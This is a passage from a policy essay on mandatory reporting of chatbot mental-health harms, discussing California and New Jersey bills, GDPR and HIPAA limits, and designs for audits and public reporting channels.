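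An earlier version of California's *SB 243* would also have required operators to undergo independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. By comparing detections with referrals, a regulator could have seen how often an operator detected suicidal thoughts but made no referral. The number of times the chatbot brought up suicide would have measured a risk factor in the assistant's own behavior. Both counts would have been as anonymous as the referral count, which the final law kept.

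### Do reporting duties lead to more surveillance?

Privacy advocates worry that a company liable for harm will watch its users more closely. The dispute came up over New Jersey's A5607, a bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* raises the objection in its headline. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that a provider could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. One committee approved the bill on October 19, 2026, and it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November.

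The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy organisation that helped write the model for the bill, argues that chatbot companies have repeatedly shown they won't put safety first voluntarily. The bill would also ban the sale of chats, limit their use for advertising, training and profiling, and generally require companies to delete them after two years. EPIC counsel Kara Williams told the committee that these protections and the liability rules were equally important.

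EPIC's answer deals with misuse of the logs better than with monitoring. Two years is a long time to keep intimate conversations, and a company could scan all of them for signs of distress during that time. But strict liability doesn't clearly encourage monitoring. A company could prevent some injuries by monitoring its users, but it could not escape liability by proving that it had monitored them carefully, and its logs might help the plaintiff. A5090, another New Jersey bill that Giella describes, would create a stronger incentive to monitor. It would fine platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would give a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts. Extensive monitoring would be an obvious way to prove those efforts.

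Reporting duties could also lead companies to keep more records on their users. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need logging and record-keeping to count their referrals under SB 243, but a counter is enough for that. Investigating an individual harm requires more detail, but the drug rule shows that companies can keep records on cases of harm without keeping records on everyone. A manufacturer must keep its files on adverse reactions for 10 years, but it needs no file on patients who had no adverse reaction. It also replaces the patient's name with a code before it reports to the FDA.

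Monitoring duties are harder to reconcile with privacy because an operator has to check everyone's chats to find the users in danger. To limit the data kept afterwards, the June version of SB 1119 would require operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would protect children if a company later sold or leaked its data, as the states feared in the Character.AI bankruptcy, but it would also make slowly growing delusions hard to detect or investigate.

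### What data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The EU's top court has ruled that data can be sensitive because of what someone could infer from it. An alert that links an account to "possible psychosis" is therefore probably health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

One exception is explicit consent, but a sentence in the terms of service isn't enough. Another applies when processing is necessary to protect the vital interests of someone physically or legally incapable of consenting. It might justify an emergency call, but hardly scanning millions of healthy people's chats. A third allows processing for public health if it is based on a law that protects people's rights. The GDPR gives the safety of medicines and medical devices as an example.

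Drug companies can cite detailed laws that require them to collect reports of side effects. AI companies have only Article 55, which requires them to keep track of serious incidents but does not mention scanning conversations. Some monitoring that is now legally doubtful could therefore become lawful under a more specific reporting law. This uncertainty can limit where companies use monitoring. When Facebook expanded its software for detecting suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the EU because of the data protection rules.

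Even when an exception applies, a company may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. If the company could answer a regulator's question with reports or private counts, it would struggle to justify storing every conversation for the same purpose. Truly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR, but computing them is covered, because a program has to process someone's health data to decide whether to count that person.

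The US federal health privacy rule under HIPAA binds hospitals but generally doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. It lets a doctor describe a patient's drug reaction to the manufacturer without the patient's authorisation, because the FDA regulates the product. The rule has no equivalent permission for general-purpose assistants, so a psychiatrist would normally need an identifiable patient's authorisation to tell OpenAI about them. It does allow reports to a public health authority that the law authorises to collect them.

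### Designs for a better reporting system

A legislature that wanted clinicians to report chatbot harms should therefore consider which office receives the reports. The June version of SB 1119 would have given California's attorney general until January 2028 to create a public reporting channel, which families could have used without going through the company. But an attorney general is a prosecutor, and a hospital probably couldn't treat one as a public health authority. The Office of Suicide Prevention, which will receive the referral counts, is part of the state's Department of Public Health and would be a more natural office to receive doctors' reports.

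Companies may also be more candid with a body that cannot punish them. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar arrangement for AI could protect an employee who reports that a safety update has failed, or a company that reports a harm before it has established the cause. It should not protect a company from lawsuits over the harm itself, so that affected families can still seek compensation.

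SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's policy agenda supports whistleblower protection in frontier safety laws. In a September 2026 statement, OpenAI also called for "clear incident-reporting rules" at the federal level. These proposals concern frontier risks, whereas for young users OpenAI's agenda emphasises parental notifications, risk assessments and independent audits.

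Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care towards minors, with safety evaluations whose results companies must publish. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that state attorneys general and independent auditors hold companies accountable for harm to users of any age. Covering all ages would include more of the known cases, since many of the people who developed delusions were adults. The June version of SB 1119 included yearly audits and gave researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data.

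Published evaluations and audits don't provide a denominator unless the rules require one, and SB 243 doesn't require operators to report their number of users. California could require chatbot operators to disclose monthly users and conversations for each model version, much as it requires self-driving car companies to disclose the miles they drive. Operators could also count the people who saw a referral, not only the referrals. In the example above, the regulator would then see that A showed referrals to 0.135% of its users each week and B to only 0.0675%.

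That difference might mean that B's users were in better mental health, so the regulator would also need to test the detectors. An auditor could open ordinary accounts and hold 1,000 scripted conversations in which a user clearly plans suicide. If B showed a referral in about 450 of them, the auditor would know that B was missing people. The company must not know which accounts are tests, or it could treat them more carefully.

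Private counts would need an extra check, because secure aggregation prevents the auditor from seeing individual answers. The auditor could submit a batch from test devices only and compare the total with the known number of referrals. Any noise added for differential privacy would barely change the total. This comparison would test the arithmetic, and attestation could confirm that users' chats go through the same program.

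Many assistants involve two companies, one that trained the model and one that built the app. The app company is more likely to hear from a family, but only the model's developer may be able to fix the fault. The drug rule addresses a similar division by letting a distributor named on the label send a serious case to the manufacturer within five days instead of reporting it to the FDA. An AI law could give app companies the same deadline for sending cases to the developer. Developers would then learn of some harms even when they keep no conversations under zero data retention.

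When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, there is no operator to file a report. The model's developer may have a duty to report under Article 55, but it will learn of a harm only if somebody tells it. A public reporting channel open to families and clinicians would reveal more harms among these users than another duty on companies would.
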